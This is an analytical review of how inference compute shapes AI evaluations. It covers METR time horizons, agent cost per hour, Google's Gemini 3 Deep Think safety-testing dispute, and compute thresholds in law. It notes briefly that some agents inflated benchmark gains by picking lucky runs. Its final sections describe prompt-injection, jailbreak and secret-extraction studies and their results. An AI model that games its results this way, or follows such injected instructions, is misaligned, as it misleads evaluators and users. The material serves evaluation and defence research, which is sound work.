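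Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". A change like that is hard to turn into a growth rate because experts' time is expensive, their verdicts are coarse, and two experts may place the bar differently. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

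### Checkable and uncheckable work

RL works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. If RL improves models more on these tasks than on others, their time horizons will rise faster than their ability to do research that a program can't score. A developer that uses time horizons to judge how close its models are to automating AI research could then conclude too early that they are close.

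Epoch AI found some evidence for this in its study of the recent acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. On a fourth, which has models write machine-learning code without external tools, progress did not clearly change pace. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent RL at that setup. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

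The most direct evidence on the other side comes from the original study, in which Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the surroundings change while the model works and whether a single mistake has serious consequences. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Lower scores on messy tasks are compatible with gains carrying over fully to messy work, provided that the gap stays the same size. A gap that grows as developers add more RL would show that gains are failing to carry over.

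However, that comparison is now dated, because it ends with models from early 2025, when large-scale RL was new. Even the messy tasks also had automatic scoring, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole, for instance by asking whether they would accept a piece of code into a project.

OpenAI and Google have since published figures on work inside their own companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with the horizons that METR's scale would predict from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

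Some of that gap may come from how task length is measured. If the companies use the time a task takes employees who know the code, and METR uses the time it takes newcomers, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found would explain much of the gap. The predicted horizons are also projections rather than direct measurements. But Naam reports that the gap with OpenAI's figure widened between June and October 2026, which a fixed difference in measurement can't explain. Either the projected horizons grow too fast, or models are improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

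There is good evidence that models are weaker at uncheckable work than their time horizons suggest, but mixed evidence on whether they are also improving at it more slowly. The rise in METR's ratings for evaluation design shows some progress, but METR can't say how much of it came from RL, and a two-step change on a verbal scale is too coarse to compare with a doubling time. Testing early and late checkpoints from one RL run on both kinds of task would show whether RL improves uncheckable work more slowly. Until someone does this, a long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that a model can run a research programme, though models' poor judgement today is little reason to rule that out for next year.

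### What an hour of AI work costs

A time horizon could also rise because evaluators and users spend more on each task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argued in December 2025 that higher spending explains part of METR's trend. Ord compared METR's headline results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible at great expense rather than what is practical.

The argument depends on an hourly cost:

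hourly cost = cost of completing a task at the 50% horizon / length of the horizon in human hours

METR could not supply this directly, because it often runs models well past the point where they stop improving. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows each model's horizon at different spending limits. For each model, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost and a later "saturation point", where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%.

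At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limits of what the models could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and warned that the newest capabilities might be too expensive to use when they first appear. The sample of models was small, and Ord suspected that the prices used for OpenAI's models were too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of o1.

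Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the relevant figure is the model's cost as a share of the human cost, since larger tasks take more work for people too. Suppose a model costs $6 to run on a one-hour task that an engineer would do for $120. A later model that costs $24 on a four-hour task is four times as expensive to run, but its cost is still 5% of the engineer's. Developers can repeat that kind of progress for a long time. If the later model costs $240 instead, the share is 50%, and one more doubling of the share would make it as expensive as the engineer.

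Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with some exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the curves behind this argument were hypothetical, so they clarified what to measure but did not show whether most of the progress was sustainable.

A later analysis of METR's public data estimated each model's token cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same work. It used the model's successful runs on tasks close to its 50% horizon. For leading models, the share was about 3% and had not risen as horizons grew. Including failed runs raised the cost of some reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost of each task, horizons still doubled about every three months.

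According to the same analysis, Ord's figures are so much higher because a model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks well beyond the horizon, which are its most expensive runs. Ord's method takes the spending limit needed to include those runs and divides it by the horizon, which is shorter than the tasks. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only once the spending limit exceeded $10. Across models, the method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs.

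The later analysis has weaknesses too. Models may succeed mainly at the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the share look too low. The token prices are estimates, and METR ran different models with different software. But none of these problems seems large enough to hide a steep rise in the share, so Greenblatt's account of the trend has better support than Ord's.

Ord's number is still useful for setting a test budget, because it reflects how much an evaluator must allow per attempt to see a model's full horizon. A cap set at the average cost of $1.29 would cut off half of the successes that average describes. The cap should also scale with the time a task takes a human, to avoid the problem with AISI's fixed limit, which ended the longest tasks first. At 1/32 of $120 an hour, the cap would be $3.75 for a one-hour task and $75 for a 20-hour one.

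The low share also leaves plenty of room to spend more. If success is still rising at 3% of the human cost, an attacker or developer willing to pay 30% could get further than the published horizon suggests. The dispute was about whether AI work would become too expensive, but for a safety test the greater concern is that METR's horizon estimates might be too low.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes the budget from the start. It is meant for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, where a simple pass or fail throws away information. Let s_A(x) be the score that an AI agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score that people reach with the same money. Then

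expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

where "sup" means, in effect, the largest amount that meets the condition. Below the horizon, a buyer typically gets more from the agent. Above it, people are better value. METR expects the curves to cross because agents have tended to make quick early gains and then run out of ideas, while people keep finding improvements.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, at a cost of about $2,500. To illustrate the calculation, suppose x dollars of a hypothetical agent's work improve the training time by 0.02 × √x percent.

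| Improvement | Cost with people | Cost with the agent | Human cost / agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,250 | $625 | 2 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,500 | 1 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 |

The expenditure horizon is $2,500, where the agent and a person cost the same. A sensible buyer would switch to people sooner, after spending $625 on the agent, because the next dollar then buys as much improvement from a person as from the agent. By that point the buyer has saved $625. METR calls the amount saved the "cost saving" and considers it closer to the agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, but harder to estimate.

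For the real agents, METR found horizons between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their final programs again, because the agents had been picking out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder compares these horizons with the roughly $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

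Inference was a minor part of the cost. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing time for experiments, partly because METR's setup kept expensive machines running throughout. A token budget alone would therefore be a poor guide to what this kind of research costs. An evaluator also has to decide how many experiments an agent may run on problems like these.

The expenditure horizon has no finite value if the agent matches or beats people at every budget. An agent that improved the training time by 1% for every $2,000, with no slowdown, would always be ahead of people who needed $2,500 for the same gain, and the two lines would never cross again. METR notes that if the same were true across all frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions, including those in several developers' safety policies. The horizon would then stop being a finite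 number at about the level of capability that is most important in those policies. The ratio in the table's last column would still work, since it could stay above 1.

Both measures ease the shortage because they don't need tasks of known length. But they do need problems on which progress is steady and easy to verify, and on which the developer has not already trained the model. METR could not confirm that last condition even for NanoGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on it. Neither measure helps with work like choosing a research direction, which has no agreed score to plot against spending.

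## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the budget at which a model is judged

METR can plot a model's results at many levels of spending, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has to choose particular budgets. In early 2026, the central question in a dispute about a Google release was which budgets to use.

### A high-compute mode without a model card

In February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses far more inference compute than the standard Gemini model. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and 48.4% on HLE without tools. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, an expensive consumer plan, could use the upgraded mode immediately. Selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply to use it in their own software.

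Google published no safety results with the release. A companion document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), describes tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, physics and chemistry. Its account of the methods omits how much inference compute the model used to achieve its scores.

Google had done more for the previous version, which came with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, that card described a comprehensive review under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks. That version was a faster variant of a system that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but needed hours to solve the problems. Google gave the slower system only to selected mathematicians and researchers.

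Critics therefore asked where the new safety report was. Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, for example, complained that companies that publish nothing escape the scrutiny more open companies get. Google corrected its first response, then said the upgrade did not trigger its framework's requirements. It added that it had done extra safety testing and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the testing but thought it unacceptable for Google to call the tests optional and publish the results late.

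The results appeared later that month in the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Deep Think turned out to run on this model, which was not yet public when Deep Think came out. Google had fully evaluated the model under its framework, mostly in Deep Think mode. The framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm, and lower *alert thresholds*, which give early warning.

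| Area | Tested with Deep Think | Main finding | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Accurate, usable information, but not detailed enough at critical stages | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | With and without | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but below the critical level | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing beliefs compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached |
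| AI research | Yes | Average of 1.27 relative to people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, up from 1.04 | Not reached |

The card also places the model below the alert threshold for misalignment. Its summaries are brief, and Mowshowitz objected to getting so little detail about a leading model.

### What the extra compute added

Once it accounted for the cost of inference, Google found that Deep Think did considerably worse on cyberattacks than the standard mode. Cost matters here because Google DeepMind's method, described in its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, estimates how far a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. If one step of an attack took $10,000 of expert labour, a standard model that did it for $2,000 would save the attacker 80%, while a slower mode that did it for $9,000 would save only 10%.

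A well-funded attacker may not care about the saving, so another of Google's findings is more reassuring. Even with a lot of inference compute, Deep Think did not appear more capable at cyberattacks than the standard mode. But the card does not give the amount of compute. AISI found large gains on cyber tasks from bigger token budgets, and both results can be right if the compute was used differently. AISI gave its models longer runs, with more chances to act and see what happened, whereas Deep Think reasons for longer. Google's result therefore doesn't rule out gains from longer runs.

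Published benchmark scores also suggest that most of Deep Think's improvement came from the new model underneath:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| HLE, without tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro accounts for 86% of the total rise on ARC-AGI-2 and 63% of the rise on HLE. The critics therefore had a better case than they realised, because Google had released access to a new and much stronger model. They thought it had put more compute behind one that people could already use.

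### Brown's reply

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had focused on the wrong problem. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that anyone willing to build a system around an existing model and spend even more on inference could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. If so, a separate safety report on Deep Think would have added little. Brown thought the real problem was that developers had not tested the underlying models across a range of inference budgets. He noted that GPT-5.2's results on the hardest tests differed greatly between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and that most developers' safety frameworks dated from around 2023, before extra inference compute helped much.

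Mowshowitz replied that Google had a duty to test either way. If outsiders could build an equally good system, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it released that model, and OpenAI and Anthropic should have done the same with their models. If Google's system was appreciably better than anything outsiders could build, that system needed its own tests. Mowshowitz added that much of the effort in using more inference goes into working out how to use it well. A product that lets anyone turn $1,000 into $1,000 worth of useful reasoning therefore gives people something new, even if an expert team could already have built it.

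Brown made the claim when people still believed that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and the published scores make it doubtful for that model. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, an earlier preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think spent 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and raised the score from 31.1% to 45.1%. That is 7 points for each tenfold increase in spending. At this rate, going from 31.1% to 84.6% would take

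(84.6 − 31.1) / 7 ≈ 7.6 tenfold increases

or about 40 million times the original spending. The estimate rests on two points and one way of using the compute, so a better system might have needed much less. Outsiders could also have started from another company's model, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% without any such help. But Brown's argument became much more plausible once Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Deep Think was then only 7.5 points ahead of a model that anyone could use.

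The complaint about testing holds whether or not outsiders could have matched Deep Think. A safety report on one high-compute mode covers the inference budget the developer chose for that product, and users can build systems that use more compute.

### Projecting to $10 million

By June 2026, Brown had turned this into proposals in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Developers would publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and would revise their benchmarks and safety frameworks to cover realistic uses with a lot of compute. In February, Brown had suggested asking what a model could do with $1,000 of inference and very good supporting software, and had praised ARC-AGI for already taking cost into account.

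Brown also considered budgets too large to test directly. An evaluator would run the model at several small budgets and project its performance at budgets as large as $10 million, which a government might pay for an important operation. AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average, so a projection from runs of that size would span six tenfold increases in spending.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Scores may rise log-linearly, as AISI's did, with each tenfold increase in spending adding the same number of points. METR also describes log-log scaling, or a power law, in which each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. METR measures this with elasticity, the ratio of the change in score to the change in spending, both on logarithmic scales.

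Suppose a test scores how many times faster a model can make a program. A $10 run makes it 10 times faster and a $100 run makes it 20 times faster. The elasticity between these budgets is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3. From $100 to $10 million there are five more tenfold increases:

| Shape of the curve after $100 | Projected speed-up at $10 million |
|---|---|
| No further gain | 20 times |
| Log-linear: 20 + 5 × 10 | 70 times |
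| Power law: 20 × 2⁵ | 640 times |

Testing at $1,000 would narrow this down a lot, because the three shapes predict speed-ups of 20, 30 and 40 times at that budget. A developer could make its prediction first, run a few tasks at the higher budget, and publish the prediction alongside the result. Even if the prediction is right at $1,000, four tenfold increases in budget would remain untested.

Low-budget runs are also a poor guide when the danger comes from abilities that appear only at high budgets. METR sees some reason to think that new models have their largest effects at high budgets, reaching scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any budget. If every low-budget run scores zero on a test, an evaluator has no trend to extrapolate.

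### How far a model can go beyond its training

A curve may also bend when a model starts using more compute than it ever used in training. Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 probably stopped improving at that point, so a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would not have done better with a million. Tillman thinks developers only began to master compute extrapolation, or improvement past the training range, in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains.

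Tillman sets the edge of the training range at an amount of compute per task, N, such that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that each use N or less. This keeps one enormous task from extending the range unless it accounts for more than 1% of the compute. Suppose a training run has a million tasks that use 10¹⁷ FLOP each and one that uses 10²¹. The ordinary tasks use 10²³ FLOP in total, so the large one accounts for just under 1% and N stays at 10¹⁷. With only 100,000 ordinary tasks, the large one would account for about 9% and N would jump to 10²¹. Tillman does not think the exact figure of 99% is important, since the aim is to find the range in which nearly all the learning took place.

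Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The *slope* compares the actual gain with the gain expected from the curve inside the training range. If f is the curve fitted below N, and C is some larger amount of compute, the slope p is the number that satisfies

actual score at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens. Below that, a model's score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase, reaching 50% at N. Beyond it, the results are as follows:

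| Tokens per task | Multiple of N | Score if the trend continued | Actual score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 60% | 58% | 0.8 |
| 10 million | 100 | 70% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 80% | 62% | 0.4 |

The ceiling is 100, because the score stops rising at 10 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only up to 100,000 tokens would predict a score of 80% at 100 million. One who tested up to a million tokens and projected the last 8-point gain forward would predict 74%. Both predictions are well above the true score of 62%.

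The opposite error is also possible, since someone who knew only that o1 had levelled off might expect the same of a newer model. Tillman suspects that many methods have no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N. Better ways of managing long contexts or dividing work among many agents could raise that ceiling further.

Outsiders can measure a capability curve but not N, because developers do not publish how much compute they spent on each training task. AISI's cyber curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, for at least two possible reasons. The developers may have trained the models on runs that long, in which case the curves could flatten soon afterwards, as o1's probably did. Or the training runs may have stopped at around a million tokens, in which case the models were already extrapolating 50-fold and might go further. The second explanation is more worrying,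 but outsiders cannot tell which is correct without knowing N.

Brown's projection is therefore most reliable inside the training range and much less reliable beyond it. The developer can best make the projection, since it knows N and can compare earlier models' ceilings. It could also publish N for the kinds of task used in its safety tests, or at least disclose how far its largest test budget exceeds N. Even knowing N would not make the projection reliable for a user who spends the compute differently. A model trained to work alone through long chains of reasoning might gain either more or less from the same compute when it works as one of a hundred agents.

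### What company policies require

Google DeepMind published its current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April, two months after the Deep Think upgrade. Google commits in it to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, in order to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. This is close to what Brown wants, but the policy doesn't set a compute budget or a method for choosing one.

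Google's rules on repeat testing fit a mode like Deep Think poorly. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. Google checks for such increases after it finishes a post-training run, so it could miss a gain that comes from raising an inference limit or improving the supporting software without further training. The check does include general benchmarks, which would have picked up a jump as large as Deep Think's.

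The policy also acknowledges that others may put much more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so tests need to be conservative. It treats AI research differently because Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than it does. For this risk, Google may look at how much its models are speeding up its own research. This is a reasonable way around the budget problem, since its researchers already use the models with as much compute as they find worthwhile. No comparable record exists for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

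Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to leave a safety buffer, so that if a model tests below the threshold, a later model should not exceed the critical level before the next round of tests. That buffer has to allow for larger inference budgets as well as better models, since a larger token budget alone lengthened the time horizons in AISI's cyber tests.

Google's reporting has become more detailed since February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on elicitation for the overall assessment, cyberattacks and manipulation.

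Anthropic and OpenAI spread their commitments across more documents than Google does. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that both have published compliance frameworks for California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act, separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic's practice is easier to compare with Google's than its policies are. Anthropic published token budgets for two of its biology tests, and these are more specific than "appropriate".

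Vague wording is common in these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median was 21% on the part of the assessment covering safeguards and monitoring against preset thresholds.

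Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Google's wording on inference compute has the same weakness. The vague wording has legal consequences in California, where SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A regulator could check a promise to test at 100 million tokens, or at $1,000 per task, much more easily than a promise to use an appropriate amount. The study's scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. Several of the policies have also changed since the assessment.

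### Laws that count training compute

Some laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. A regulator can apply such a rule before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can predict whether a planned training run will exceed the threshold.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
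| US Executive Order 14110, now revoked | above 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |
| MIRI's proposed monitored threshold | above 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI's proposed post-training threshold | above 10²³ | Ban on larger post-training runs |
| MIRI's proposed strict threshold | above 10²⁴ | Ban on larger training runs |

MIRI's thresholds are part of a proposed international agreement to halt superintelligence development until it can be done safely. They are lower than the others because they are meant to stop development rather than to select the largest models for extra checks.

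Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* uses DeepSeek-R1 to show how a capable model can fall below a training-compute threshold. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. The example shows that training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, because R1 also benefited from RL and an efficient base model. Even more models would have fallen below the old American threshold, including most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

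Ord worries that inference could weaken these thresholds in two ways. Users could use a lot of inference compute to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Developers could also use inference to produce training data for a better model of about the same size.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla examined both routes in the August 2026 analysis that MIRI published. The data came mostly from runs by Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, HLE and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each range of token use, Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores. The averages rose with token use at first, then levelled off. Models with more training compute did better at any given token budget.

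A single example supplies the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute therefore took

log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude

of extra inference. The post gives this figure as 1.4, which would be a factor of 25 instead of 14. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier, so the slip does not overturn the comparison. But it does make inference look like a more expensive substitute than the data suggest. Making up for Ord's three orders of magnitude would take about 16,000 times as much inference at a rate of 1.4, and about 3,000 times as much at the corrected rate.

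The rate also affects where a regulator should set a threshold. To catch any model that users could raise to the level of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by using 100 times as much inference compute, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at a rate of 1.4, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at a rate of 1.2.

Neither number is very reliable. Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into bands of training compute that are half an order of magnitude wide, so a model in the lower band could have from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude less training compute than a model in the higher band. That range alone would allow an exchange rate from about 0.8 to 2.3, although averaging over several models makes the extremes unlikely. Many of the training compute figures are also outside estimates, because the developers do not disclose them.

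### Why these curves flatten

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that diminishing returns weaken Ord's first worry. If the curves flatten, a model's training compute limits how much inference can improve it. AISI's agent tests seem to be evidence against this, since scores kept rising with tens of millions of tokens.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the tasks. Ruiloba Portilla's data gives token totals for a whole benchmark, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. The 1.6 million tokens in the example are therefore about 8,000 per question, and the 111,300 are fewer than 600. In its cyber tests, AISI allowed 50 million tokens for one attempt at one task, about 6,000 times the larger per-question figure. A science question may need only a few pages of working, beyond which extra tokens would help little.

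Redwood Research offers a general explanation. It expects a model's costs to grow in step with task length at first, as a person's would, and performance then to level off, later for more capable models. On a benchmark of short questions, extra tokens can stop helping after a few thousand, while the same model might still benefit from more during a long network attack.

Saturation also plays a part. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, so nearly any curve on that benchmark has to flatten for the best models.

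Ruiloba Portilla's method of building the curves may also exaggerate the flattening. Each point averages a different group of models, so the curves do not show what happens when one model gets more tokens. The top range might contain only a few runs, some by models that write at length without reasoning well. The ten best scores in that range would then be lower because there were fewer good models to choose from. Ruiloba Portilla recognises that the data is sparse, is weighted towards science and checkable questions, and leaves out the gains from trying a task many times and choosing the best attempt.

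One comparison in the analysis avoids the problem by varying reasoning effort within two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model's advantage tends to be greater on harder benchmarks.

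If that pattern holds for dangerous tasks, it supports part of the case for training thresholds. Extra tokens can't raise a small model to a larger one's level if the small model lacks the skill to use them, which was apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5's problem in AISI's simulated company network. Training compute is therefore still useful for a first sorting of models. But the flattening on short questions gives regulators little reason to assume that a model below the threshold will stay safe in long runs as an agent.

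Ord's second route is harder to check from outside, because public data don't show whether developers are repeating the cycle of inference and training. Ruiloba Portilla does find the route's preconditions in place. Models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of training compute, which makes them cheaper to run and so makes training data cheaper to generate.

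### Rules for the deployed system

Adding inference compute to the training total would hardly change the result for one user's project, even an attack with a very large token budget. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, and gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters. A run of 100 million tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, ignoring the extra work that long contexts require. OpenAI used an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model, enough for almost five million such runs.

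Caparelli Piochi instead proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. For high-risk uses, developers would also keep logs of the model's reasoning for auditors. These rules could go into the technical annexes of the EU's code of practice, and they would have made Google test Deep Think at the settings it was selling.

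A limit on one call doesn't limit a whole project, though. As Caparelli Piochi points out, an agent can make hundreds of calls for a single task, and tests of one call miss what emerges when an agent combines them with tools. Brown's imagined outsider also builds a more powerful system from ordinary calls. Evaluators would therefore have to set the budget for the complete task. Developers also can't control how much compute people use on models with downloadable weights, so the proposal is limited to disclosure in those cases.

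Any budget fixed in dollars will also buy more over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given level on Artificial Analysis's general index has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. This figure is very uncertain, since a weighted average gives a factor of 27 without one outlying level and 32,000 with it. If dangerous capabilities followed the median trend, an attack that needed $10 million of inference one year would need about $137,000 the next. A developer might dismiss a $10 million test as unrealistic for criminals, but criminals could be able to afford the same attack before the developer's next major release.

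## The same model tested with longer reasoning

The inference budget can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they think before answering, and researchers can measure the effect by changing only that setting.

Some studies instead compare long and short attempts made at the same reasoning setting. This is weaker evidence about the effect of a larger budget, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. Comparing attempts by length sometimes gives the opposite result from raising the budget.

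### Resisting adversarial prompts

*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a January 2025 OpenAI study by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, tested attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. The simplest tests used maths problems. Each prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, in which the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Every problem had one correct answer, so it was always clear whether an attack had worked.

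The researchers also varied the attacker's effort, for example by allowing a longer block of text or up to 25 tries. More effort made the attacks succeed more often, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same thing happened in most versions of a browsing task with instructions planted in a web page. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

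Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers also tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
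| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level is the weakest on both measures. The top three levels perform practically the same against prompts from other levels, so nearly all of the improvement on that measure came from the first two increases.

In one of the three kinds of exception, some attacks became more successful with extra reasoning before becoming less successful with still more. For example, if the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the model had to solve the problem first, which it could not do with very little reasoning.

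Extra reasoning also did little when the rule was ambiguous, since it can help a model apply a rule but can't settle what an unclear one should allow. In one test, an attacking program reworded harmful requests until they looked innocent and succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policy, under which answering the reworded request was often not a clear violation.

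The third exception is that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of attempts than in those of median length. In these long attempts, the models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Raising the setting still made the models safer on average.

When the rules are clear, a test with short reasoning will usually overstate how vulnerable a model is with longer reasoning. Tests at the lowest reasoning settings are less reliable, because the model may resist an attack only for lack of skill.

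### When an attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models. They controlled the length of reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut it off and prompted it for a final answer. If it finished early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

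QwQ-32B also improved when it was allowed to reason for longer. Between the shortest and longest limits, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. In the planted-instruction test, the prompts instructed the models not to follow any other instructions in the text, so the test again measured how well they applied a clear rule.

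Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning itself instead of the final answer, and the trend reversed. On planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's score fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, models' scores fell by 20% to 40%. The paper explains this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something unsafe, then over L tokens

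P(at least one unsafe token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

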